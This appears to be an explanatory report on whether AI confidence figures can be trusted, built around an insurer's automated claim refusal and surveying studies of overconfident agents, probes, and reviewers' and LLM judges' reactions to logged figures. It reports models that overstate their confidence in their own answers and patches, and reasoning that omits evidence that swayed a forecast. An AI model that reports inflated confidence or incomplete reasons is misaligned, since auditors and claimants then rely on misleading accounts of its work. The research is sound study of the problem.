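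These results concern how readily the model stands by an answer. They don't show that committing raised the model's confidence, because the confidence rating came before the decision to commit. Testing that would require varying the commitment while keeping the answer the same.

The 90% for claim 4127 may be a better measure of how readily the system would stand by its refusal than of the chance that the auditors will agree. The insurer could check by giving the system the option of passing each audited claim to a person. If the stated figures are much better at predicting which claims the system passes on than at predicting its errors, they are more useful for routing claims than for judging decisions.

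### The same answer, presented as the model's own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports an experiment closer to the missing test. The researchers took exam questions with four options and inserted each option into the conversation in turn, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models' confidence was when the answer appeared to be their own.

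| Form of confidence | Six open models, average | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Phrase, such as "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but less than 2 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It also appeared on open-ended questions, where it averaged between 8 and 16.5 points for stated percentages, depending on the dataset.

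Confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. It averaged between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's. Sycophancy, the common tendency of models to defer to what users believe, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. That is reasonable when the model chose the answer, but here the researchers had inserted all four.

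The experiment on exam questions is the best evidence that commitment raises confidence, because it kept the question and answer the same and varied only who seemed to have given the answer. However, the model had not weighed the options and settled on one, so a real decision could have a larger or smaller effect.

The remedy is to ask for confidence in a new conversation that presents the answer as the user's. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages by 0.18 on average across the six open models. But confidence fell for right answers as well as wrong ones, so ordinary recalibration might have achieved part of the improvement. The chat format is also a smaller problem than post-training itself. Post-training raised the ECE of token probabilities by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added 2.7.

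### What probes detect and stated confidence misses

If a stated figure partly reflects commitment, a probe trained on outcomes might do better. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, such a probe had about half the calibration error of the stated figures but was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Sarfati and colleagues also found that a probe applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already separated them with an AUROC of about 0.76. The model's final stated confidence did no better, so the reasoning added little to this signal.

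A similar probe often detected the effect of evidence that the written reasoning left out. In 78.5% of the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. An organisation with access to the model's activations could use such changes to find cases where the written reasons omit something that affected the forecast.

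Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models detect errors in their own earlier work. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the model's answer to one step with a wrong number, for example by adding 1 or confusing hours with minutes. In four small models, one of them tested both with and without reasoning, a probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The probe still worked on types of error missing from its training data.

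The models' stated confidence did not reveal the corruption. It clustered at the two ends of the scale, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones. The probe is not a good replacement for the stated figure, since it could not predict which problems the model would get wrong because of the corruption. Its AUROC for that was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance.

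An insurer could therefore use such a probe to flag a file where the model may have misread a date, but not to estimate the chance that the refusal is wrong. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and solved fewer than a third of even the clean problems, so the result may not apply to stronger systems.

### Before the reasons, after them, or in a separate call

A confidence figure that the model gives before its reasons cannot have been fitted to them. To get one, the insurer could run claim 4127 without reasoning and log a provisional decision with its confidence. Comparing these with the final record would show whether reasoning changed either one. The same comparison across the 500 audited claims would show whether the written reasons make the system more accurate or only more confident.

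The provisional decision should come from a separate run, because a model given its own earlier answer may stick to it. Young's results suggest that the model's reasoning would often not mention the earlier answer's influence. Many hosted models have built-in reasoning that customers cannot switch off, so even a figure placed early in the visible answer would come after hidden reasoning.

Asking for the confidence figure after the model has given its reasons lets the figure reflect what the model found, such as an added clause that restores cover. But any misreading in those reasons can distort the figure, and so can the extra confidence that models have in their own answers. If the insurer wants a figure for this particular refusal, it has to accept these risks or ask again elsewhere.

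A separate call can present the file and the decision as somebody else's work. This should reduce the own-answer effect, and leaving out the written reasons would keep a persuasive but mistaken argument from influencing the rating. But the same model may misread the same clause again. A separate request also doesn't guarantee that the rating measures correctness, since the ratings in the commitment study came from a separate step and still showed the gap.

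None of these experiments compares all three arrangements on the same document-based decisions with audited outcomes. They also don't show whether the separate call should include the reasons, which might help the model find a mistake or lead it to repeat one. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the own-answer tests, so the size of the effect in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is unknown. The insurer could test this on its own system by collecting all three figures for its 500 audited claims, scoring each against the decision it refers to, and comparing their Brier scores and AUROCs. It would have to pay for the extra model calls but would not need new audits.

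## Can one figure cover a task of many steps?

So far, the insurer's system has only decided whether the policy covers claim 4127. Suppose the insurer now lets it handle the whole claim. It finds the policy that was in force, looks up the weather on the day of the loss, decides whether to pay, and sends the claimant a letter. A system that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps is called an *agent*. Its log may hold a confidence figure for each step, one for the whole task, or a single figure that could refer to either a step or the whole task.

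### Right steps and successful tasks

The 90% on claim 4127 applies to the coverage decision, as does the audit's finding that such decisions were right 75% of the time. The task can fail even if that decision is right, for example if the letter cites an exclusion from an older policy. It can also succeed after a mistake. If the agent copies the wrong date from the file, the weather service may show no storm on that day, prompting the agent to correct the date.

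A system can finish a task without succeeding at it. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports 250 runs in which GPT-5 tried to repair software, five on each of 50 tasks. It submitted a *patch*, a proposed change to the code, in every run, but the patch passed the project's tests in only 44% of them. On 19 of the tasks, all five patches failed.

### Why step figures do not multiply

If a task succeeds only when both of its two steps do, multiplying the steps' confidence figures can give the wrong figure for the task, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove this using steps whose success depends on the same toss of a fair coin.

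| How the steps are linked | Step 1 succeeds on | Step 2 succeeds on | Product of the figures | True success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same side of the coin | heads | heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Opposite sides | heads | tails | 1/4 | 0 |

Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a calibrated figure for each. The step figures are the same in both rows, so no other formula that uses only those figures could be right in both.

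Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates of two steps, $\rho$ the correlation between their outcomes, and $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ the standard deviation of each outcome. The chance that both steps succeed is

$$\Pr(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2.$$

Multiplying the confidence figures for each step gives the right figure for the whole task only when the correlation between steps, $\rho$, is 0. With two steps at 90%, the product is 81% and the error is small, because the true rate must lie between 80% and 90%. With ten steps at 90%, the product is about 35%, but the true rate could be anything from 0 to 90%.

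Multiplying does give the right figure for the whole task if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. In the coin example, the second factor would be 1 in the first row and 0 in the second. But an agent may not have detected its earlier errors, so the figures it ordinarily gives for each step may not estimate these chances.

The proof counts a step as successful if it achieves its own immediate goal. If a step counted only when the task could still succeed afterwards, step 1 in the second row would always fail, and 50% would no longer be calibrated. That definition removes the counterexample, but nobody can observe whether a step meets it while the agent is working, and estimating this is as hard as estimating whether the task will succeed.

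The proof also assumes that no later step repairs an error. Lin and colleagues studied repairs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents had up to 50 steps to complete a chore, and used a planning program to measure how far the agent was from its goal. After a first error, two small open models got back to their earlier distance in about 60% of runs, but at most 10% of these tasks succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps used to undo the damage.

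In the same test, the success rates of Qwen3.5-9B's first 20 steps multiplied to 0.49, but 62% of runs had no error in those steps. The product was too low because the steps were linked. Overconfident step figures make the product too high. When Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the multiplied figures. In the one condition where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the gap as the links did.

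Averaging step scores or taking their minimum is no safer in general. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), averaging one set of step scores gave an AUROC of 0.725 for predicting success on telecom support tasks. Combining the same scores another way gave 0.228, which means that failed tasks mostly ranked above successful ones.

Another approach multiplies figures for the conditions of success instead of the steps. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) have a language model split "the task succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "there are no new defects". It finds evidence for or against each claim in the log, rates each claim separately, and multiplies the ratings. For agents running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, the resulting figures had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.13 on three benchmarks. When the same rating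 model gave a single figure for the whole task, the ECE was 0.18 to 0.49.

The AUROC, however, barely changed on two of the benchmarks and fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on software repair. Multiplying numbers below 1 lowers the result, which helps when the original figure is far too high. Much of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the figures rather than from better information about which tasks failed.

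### Estimates before, during and after 100 software tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 100 software tasks, each of which the project's tests could check. One copy of each model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success at different points:

- Before the work, it could read the code but not run or change it.
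- During the work, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct.
- In a variant of the last test, it had to look for faults before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
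| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE before / after / looking for faults | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 |
| AUROC before / after / looking for faults | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

The estimates made after the work were two to three and a half times the true success rates, with Brier scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Using the model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

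Seeing the finished patch did not help the models tell success from failure. All three had a slightly higher AUROC when they gave their estimates before the work, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, which in fact failed, the same model estimated 82%.

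During the work, average estimates fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude. They fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the decline is little evidence of growing awareness of trouble. Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

Prompting the models to look for faults lowered every model's expected calibration error (ECE). For a patch meant to add a missing search field to a library catalogue, confidence was 85% in the ordinary review. It was 25% in the fault-finding review, which showed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and the patch did fail. But the models were still at least 70% confident in 45% of the failed patches, compared with 72% of them in the ordinary review.

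Agreement between the models did not mean they were right. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models agreed on 87% of the tasks before the work began, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so nearly all the agreements must have been predictions of success. With the fault-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

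Favoring their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

The study covers only software, and the AUROCs are imprecise because Gemini succeeded on just 22 tasks. Calibration varies among more recent models. In a test of agents that answer questions, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

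### An ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.58

When GPT-5.2 Codex looked for faults, its estimates fell by about 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones. This shifted the whole scale without adding information about which patches had succeeded. Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method, corrected the scale better, reducing the expected calibration error (ECE) of the standard after-the-work estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. But it keeps tasks in the same order, so it cannot improve the estimates' AUROC, which was only 0.58.

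An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 35 of 100 tasks succeed and the corrected figure takes only two values.

| Corrected figure | Tasks | Successes | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28% | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| 42% | 50 | 21 | 29 |

The figures match the success rates exactly, so the ECE is 0. But 60% of successful tasks and 45% of failed tasks have the higher figure, so the AUROC is 0.58. The Brier score is 0.223, compared with 0.228 for writing 35% on every task. A reviewer could trust the figures as averages, but 29 of the 50 tasks with the higher figure failed.

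If the original figures barely distinguish tasks that succeeded from tasks that failed, a good correction moves them almost all the way to the overall success rate. The near-zero ECE then shows little more than that someone measured that rate correctly.

Other studies of code-writing systems found the same pattern. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recalibrated the token probabilities of a small DeepSeek model on Python tasks and got an ECE of 0.002, an AUROC of 0.520, and a Brier score about the same as a constant figure's. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), recalibration greatly reduced the Brier score, but it was still barely better than a constant figure's. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) doesn't highlight the lowest ECE in its comparison tables because methods that push all the figures toward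 one value can get an ECE close to zero.

### Checking the figure along the way

An insurer might want a confidence figure while the agent is still working, so that someone can step in before the agent sends the letter. Such a figure has to be calibrated against the final outcome separately at each step, among the runs that reach that step. This is stricter than calibration over all steps together, where figures that are too low early on can cancel out figures that are too high later.

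In August 2026, Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated estimates with a baseline that predicts success only from the number of steps taken so far. They ran the comparison on ALFWorld and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles.

| | Stated estimate: ECE | Stated estimate: AUROC | Step count: ECE | Step count: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
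| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step-count baseline. In ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better. Successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the limit, so a high step count predicts failure. Llama's stated estimates tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, Qwen's estimates ranked runs slightly better than the step count, but the difference could be due to chance. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates ranked runs clearly better than the step count but were much worse calibrated.

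Lin and colleagues fitted the baseline to outcomes, which gave it an advantage in calibration. It had no such advantage over recalibrated estimates, but in ALFWorld it still ranked runs better than they did.

All four combinations of model and task became more overconfident late in the run. On HotpotQA, Qwen's average estimate was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single correction fitted to all checkpoints cut the overall ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. An insurer that recalibrates its agent's estimates would have to check early and late steps separately.

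In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence can become informative only at the last step. They tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on long web searches and expert questions. The AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, but averaged 0.85 at the last step. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so an early figure might describe an approach unrelated to the final answer. On command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often, the AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through.

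Even the final confidence figures in the search tasks were far too high, with an ECE of 0.34, but they were still useful for deciding which tasks to redo. Restarting a finished task when its confidence was low produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent partway, for a similar number of steps.

The 0.85 is also much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ratings made after the work. The two studies used different tasks and gave the model different information. In the search tasks, the agent rated its own result and could see the whole history, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers saw only the task, the code and the finished patch. Neither study tested whether this difference in information explains the gap.

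### Fitting confidence to the final outcome

Developers can also skip the step labels and fit a figure directly to whether the task succeeded. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of a whole run, such as how those probabilities change between steps. They then use past outcomes to fit a simple formula that turns the features into a probability of success. The table compares the best version of this method with stated confidence on three question sets.

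| | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Fitted figure: ECE | Fitted figure: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short factual questions | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| Very hard expert questions | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On the hardest questions, the ECE fell by 95%, but the fitted figure was hardly better at identifying which answers were right. The AUROC gains on the other two sets are better evidence that the features contain extra information.

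Mammen and colleagues fitted a probe to the activations of three small coding models at the points where they chose an action. The probe predicted task success with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for recalibrated token probabilities. An insurer can't use either method if its provider withholds both activations and token probabilities.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself. At every step, Qwen2.5-7B states a confidence $c$ that the task will eventually succeed, and when the run is over, each step earns a reward based on

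$$1 - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome of the whole task. This is the Brier penalty turned into a reward, but it uses the final result instead of the correctness of the step.

On recorded runs from three simulated environments, training raised the AUROC of the confidence figures from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79–0.86, and the trained confidence beat it in only one environment. When Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63–0.81, so it contained some information beyond step number and output length.

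In live ALFWorld runs, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from learning to state low confidence, since failing runs are long and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful ones. The first three steps are a better test because the step count is almost useless for predicting success there. On those steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the success rate among the most confident tenth rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

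Hathidara then compared several attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training did not measurably improve the agent's ability to tell a successful attempt from a failing one, although that ability improved somewhat early in the runs of a text-based game. The agent had mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. Such a figure could help the insurer decide which claims to give to a person from the start, but it might not show that the agent had just misread the date on claim 4127.

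## Do logged confidence figures mislead auditors and reviewers?

A wrong confidence figure does harm only if somebody relies on it, and a calibrated one helps only if its reader understands it. The 90% on claim 4127 could have four kinds of reader:

- A claims handler sees it on screen while deciding whether to accept the system's refusal.
- A reviewer opens the record months later because the claimant has complained.
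- An auditor samples hundreds of records to find out how well the system works.
- A second language model reads the log and flags decisions that look wrong.

Most experiments with confidence figures put people in the claims handler's position. Experiments with professional auditors test how they treat evidence from AI but don't include a confidence figure, and the main test of language models as judges uses phrases of doubt instead of percentages. A search for experiments on auditors and confidence scores found none in which people read a stored figure after the decision. Any answer about logs must therefore be inferred from related situations.

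Readers can err by relying too much on a machine's output (*automation bias*) or by giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine (*algorithm aversion*).

### An assistant with the wrong confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants looked at a photo and decided whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. An AI assistant then gave its answer with a confidence percentage, and participants could change theirs. Without help, people got about 65% of the photos right, and the researchers scripted the assistant to get 70% right. They split participants into three groups of 42, for which the assistant's confidence averaged 60%, 70% and 80%.

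Participants did ten practice tasks, answered questions about the assistant and then did thirty more tasks. In the first experiment, nobody learned which answers were right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident assistant recognised this, and most thought its confidence was about right. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants at the start whether their assistant was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on every practice task. This time, 74% recognised the overconfidence.

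| Assistant's average confidence | Recognised the problem | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, no warning | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, no warning | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, no warning | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, warning and feedback | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, told it was calibrated, with feedback | – | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
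| 80%, warning and feedback | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The percentages for correct advice are high, apparently because they include tasks where the person already had the right answer, so only the differences between groups are informative.

In the first experiment, people with the overconfident assistant followed 41% of its wrong advice, compared with 28% for people with the calibrated one, but they followed no more correct advice. The assistant was wrong on nine of the thirty tasks, so the difference was about one more wrong answer per person. The warning and feedback reduced this effect, but people then failed to follow correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They also trusted the assistant's answers less, although it was right as often as before.

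An insurer could cause the same problem by leaving 0.90 in its records and telling reviewers that the system is overconfident. People who saw calibrated confidence figures gained the most in both experiments, which is a reason to correct the figure itself. But the experiments used an easy, low-stakes task, and professional claims handlers may react differently.

Calibrated confidence doesn't always improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw a model's confidence, which was well calibrated. When it was above 80%, they adopted the model's answer more often than participants who saw no confidence. Their final answers were no more accurate, probably because the cases that were hard for the model were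 also hard for people. People were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so their own judgment was no improvement even when the model's confidence was low.

By contrast, well-calibrated confidence scores raised the accuracy of 184 people solving logic puzzles by 20% in an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues. People can check the answer to a puzzle by working through it, which may explain the difference. A reviewer can also check the system's answer with the complete policy, but not with the log entry alone.

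### Long explanations

The record for claim 4127 contains written reasons as well as a number, and the reasons also affect how much people trust the decision. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people exam and trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, but no confidence figure from the model. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities.

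| | Model's AUROC | Readers' AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the exam questions they were also strongly overconfident. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers used to more accurate answers may have overestimated these more than they would in ordinary use.

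In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' stated confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and their length, from a bare statement of about nine words to an explanation of about a hundred. Readers adjusted their estimates to the wording, as they should. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them recognise wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

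The models had also written the unsure explanations on request, regardless of their token probabilities. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The readers' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because few readers knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

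A long justification for the refusal could therefore make a reviewer more confident in it without making a mistake easier to find. The experiment doesn't show how readers respond to a percentage and an explanation together, which is what most decision records contain.

### What people take 90% to mean

Readers may also disagree about what the percentage measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report interviews with eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

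A reviewer who thinks the 90% on claim 4127 means "already verified" might not open the policy. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this belief is, and professional reviewers may have training that the interviewed users lacked.

Some interviewees used confidence figures to decide how much checking to do themselves. This is sensible if the figures distinguish well between correct and incorrect decisions.

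Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each saw one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. Most answers indicated high or low confidence with a percentage (such as "85%" or "30%"), a label or a cautious sentence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small effect for such a large difference in stated confidence. People may pay less attention to a screenshot of somebody else's question than to a decision they have to make themselves, which could explain why Li and colleagues found a larger effect.

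### Uncertainty by word, by step or for the whole answer

A log could also store uncertainty about parts of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail makes people more careful. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. There were four groups of 48:

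- One saw only the answer.
- One saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the model had stated.
- One saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own stated uncertainty.
- One saw the answer with less probable words shaded in darker red, based on token probabilities.

People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw only the answer. People who saw the diagram agreed about as often as the answer-only group but checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for the answer-only group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One explained that the tool already summarised the key information.

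The single score is the display most like the confidence field in a log. It had no significant effect on agreement or on the overall amount of checking, though it made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the score reported searching the web more often when the model was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%), while the group without uncertainty information showed no such difference. The score may therefore have directed some checking to the model's errors. But none of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate.

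The three displays differed in their design and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all of the differences in the results. The results still count against the assumption that an insurer can make reviewers more careful by logging more figures. Readers seem to have done less checking of their own because the diagram looked like the product of careful checking.

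### Prediction sets

A conformal set shows uncertainty as a list of possible answers. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people worked on three tasks, including identifying objects in photos. For each task, 50 people saw conformal sets, 50 saw lists of a fixed length, and 50 were in a control group. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed-length lists on all three tasks, with medium effect sizes. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated how difficult a case was.

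This is better evidence of a benefit than there is for most percentages, but a short list helps most when there are many possible answers. The set for claim 4127 contains both "covered" and "not covered", so it doesn't show which is more likely.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the more general problem that nobody has defined the best way to use such a set. If a reviewer has a calibrated probability of 75% that the refusal is right, they can weigh a 25% chance of wronging a customer against the cost of paying a claim the policy excludes. A set gives no probabilities for the answers in it, so the reviewer cannot make this calculation.

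### Professional auditors and advice from AI

Evidence from accounting suggests that auditors are often reluctant to rely on AI. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence, from either the audit firm's AI system or a human specialist, that contradicted a client's financial estimate. Auditors proposed smaller corrections to the estimate when the evidence came from the AI, especially when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

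Peecher, Stirnkorb, Yamoah and Pietsch looked for a cause in two later experiments. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) reports that they recruited experienced auditors in the Netherlands and had some write about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest. The auditors then assessed a client's estimate with the help of a specialist, who always reached the same conclusion but varied in reliance on AI (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). Auditors who had written about their weakest skill, often a digital one, heavily discounted good AI-based advice, while those who had written about their strongest skill discounted it less. A reader's reaction to an AI's output can therefore depend on factors unrelated to that output.

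How a system is described can also affect how much auditors rely on it. In an experiment reported in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023), auditors assessed a client's valuation of a patent and received a different estimate from their own firm's algorithm. When economic conditions were uncertain, they gave the algorithm's estimate more weight if the researchers had told them the algorithm could learn from new information.

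Other results suggest too much trust. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports a "halo effect", in which auditors' impressions of how sophisticated a tool is can bias their judgment. The bias did not appear when a supervisor had expressed concern that auditors were overlooking signs of misstatements. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers at companies that use AI accepted more of an auditor's correction to their estimates when the evidence came from an AI system than from a person.

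In these experiments, auditors used AI as a tool to check somebody else's figures, whereas the insurer's auditors reviewing claim 4127 check the AI's own decision. The descriptions of the experiments also don't mention a confidence figure, so the auditors may have been reacting only to the source of the advice. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that an inflated figure always produces too much trust. An auditor who distrusts AI might ignore the 90% and overturn a correct refusal.

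The two errors don't cancel out, because distrust lowers a reader's opinion of right and wrong decisions alike, as it did for the people Li and colleagues warned.

### A second model as the reader

Companies increasingly use language models to judge the output of other models, and an insurer could have one screen its whole log. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests whether such judges penalise answers that express doubt. The researchers took answers that people had already marked right or wrong and added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" without changing the content. Five models then judged each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The table shows how often they accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

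| Judge | No phrase added | Confident phrase | Doubtful phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

GPT-4o rejected about one in five of these right answers only because of a phrase expressing doubt. It also rejected more of the wrong answers, 89% instead of 82%, so the phrase made it stricter in general. In a smaller test, such phrases hardly affected nine human judges, whose verdicts were accurate 87.3% of the time without a phrase and 87.0% with a doubtful one.

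The bias can reverse a comparison. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. That fell to 22.8% after the researchers added doubtful phrases to GPT-4o's answers.

All five judges are at least two years old, and newer models may have less of this bias. The judges were also tested with added phrases, whereas the log for claim 4127 contains a number. The closest evidence on numbers comes from Leng and colleagues, whose reward models gave a higher rating to whichever of two identical answers had the higher confidence score. If the insurer's second model has the same bias, it will flag decisions that honestly report low confidence and miss mistakes reported with high confidence.

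The insurer can test this by having the second model judge the 500 audited claims twice, once with "confidence: 0.90" in every record and once with "confidence: 0.60", and counting how many verdicts change. If many do, the insurer should remove the confidence field before the model reads the log.

### From the screen to the log

A confidence figure may influence someone who reviews claim 4127 months later more or less than it influenced the participants in these experiments. Li and colleagues had people choose their own answer before they saw the assistant's. A reviewer usually sees the refusal, the reasons and the 90% before forming an opinion, which may give the figure more influence. But a reviewer also has more time, can read the policy and knows that the claimant disputes the decision, all of which may reduce that influence.

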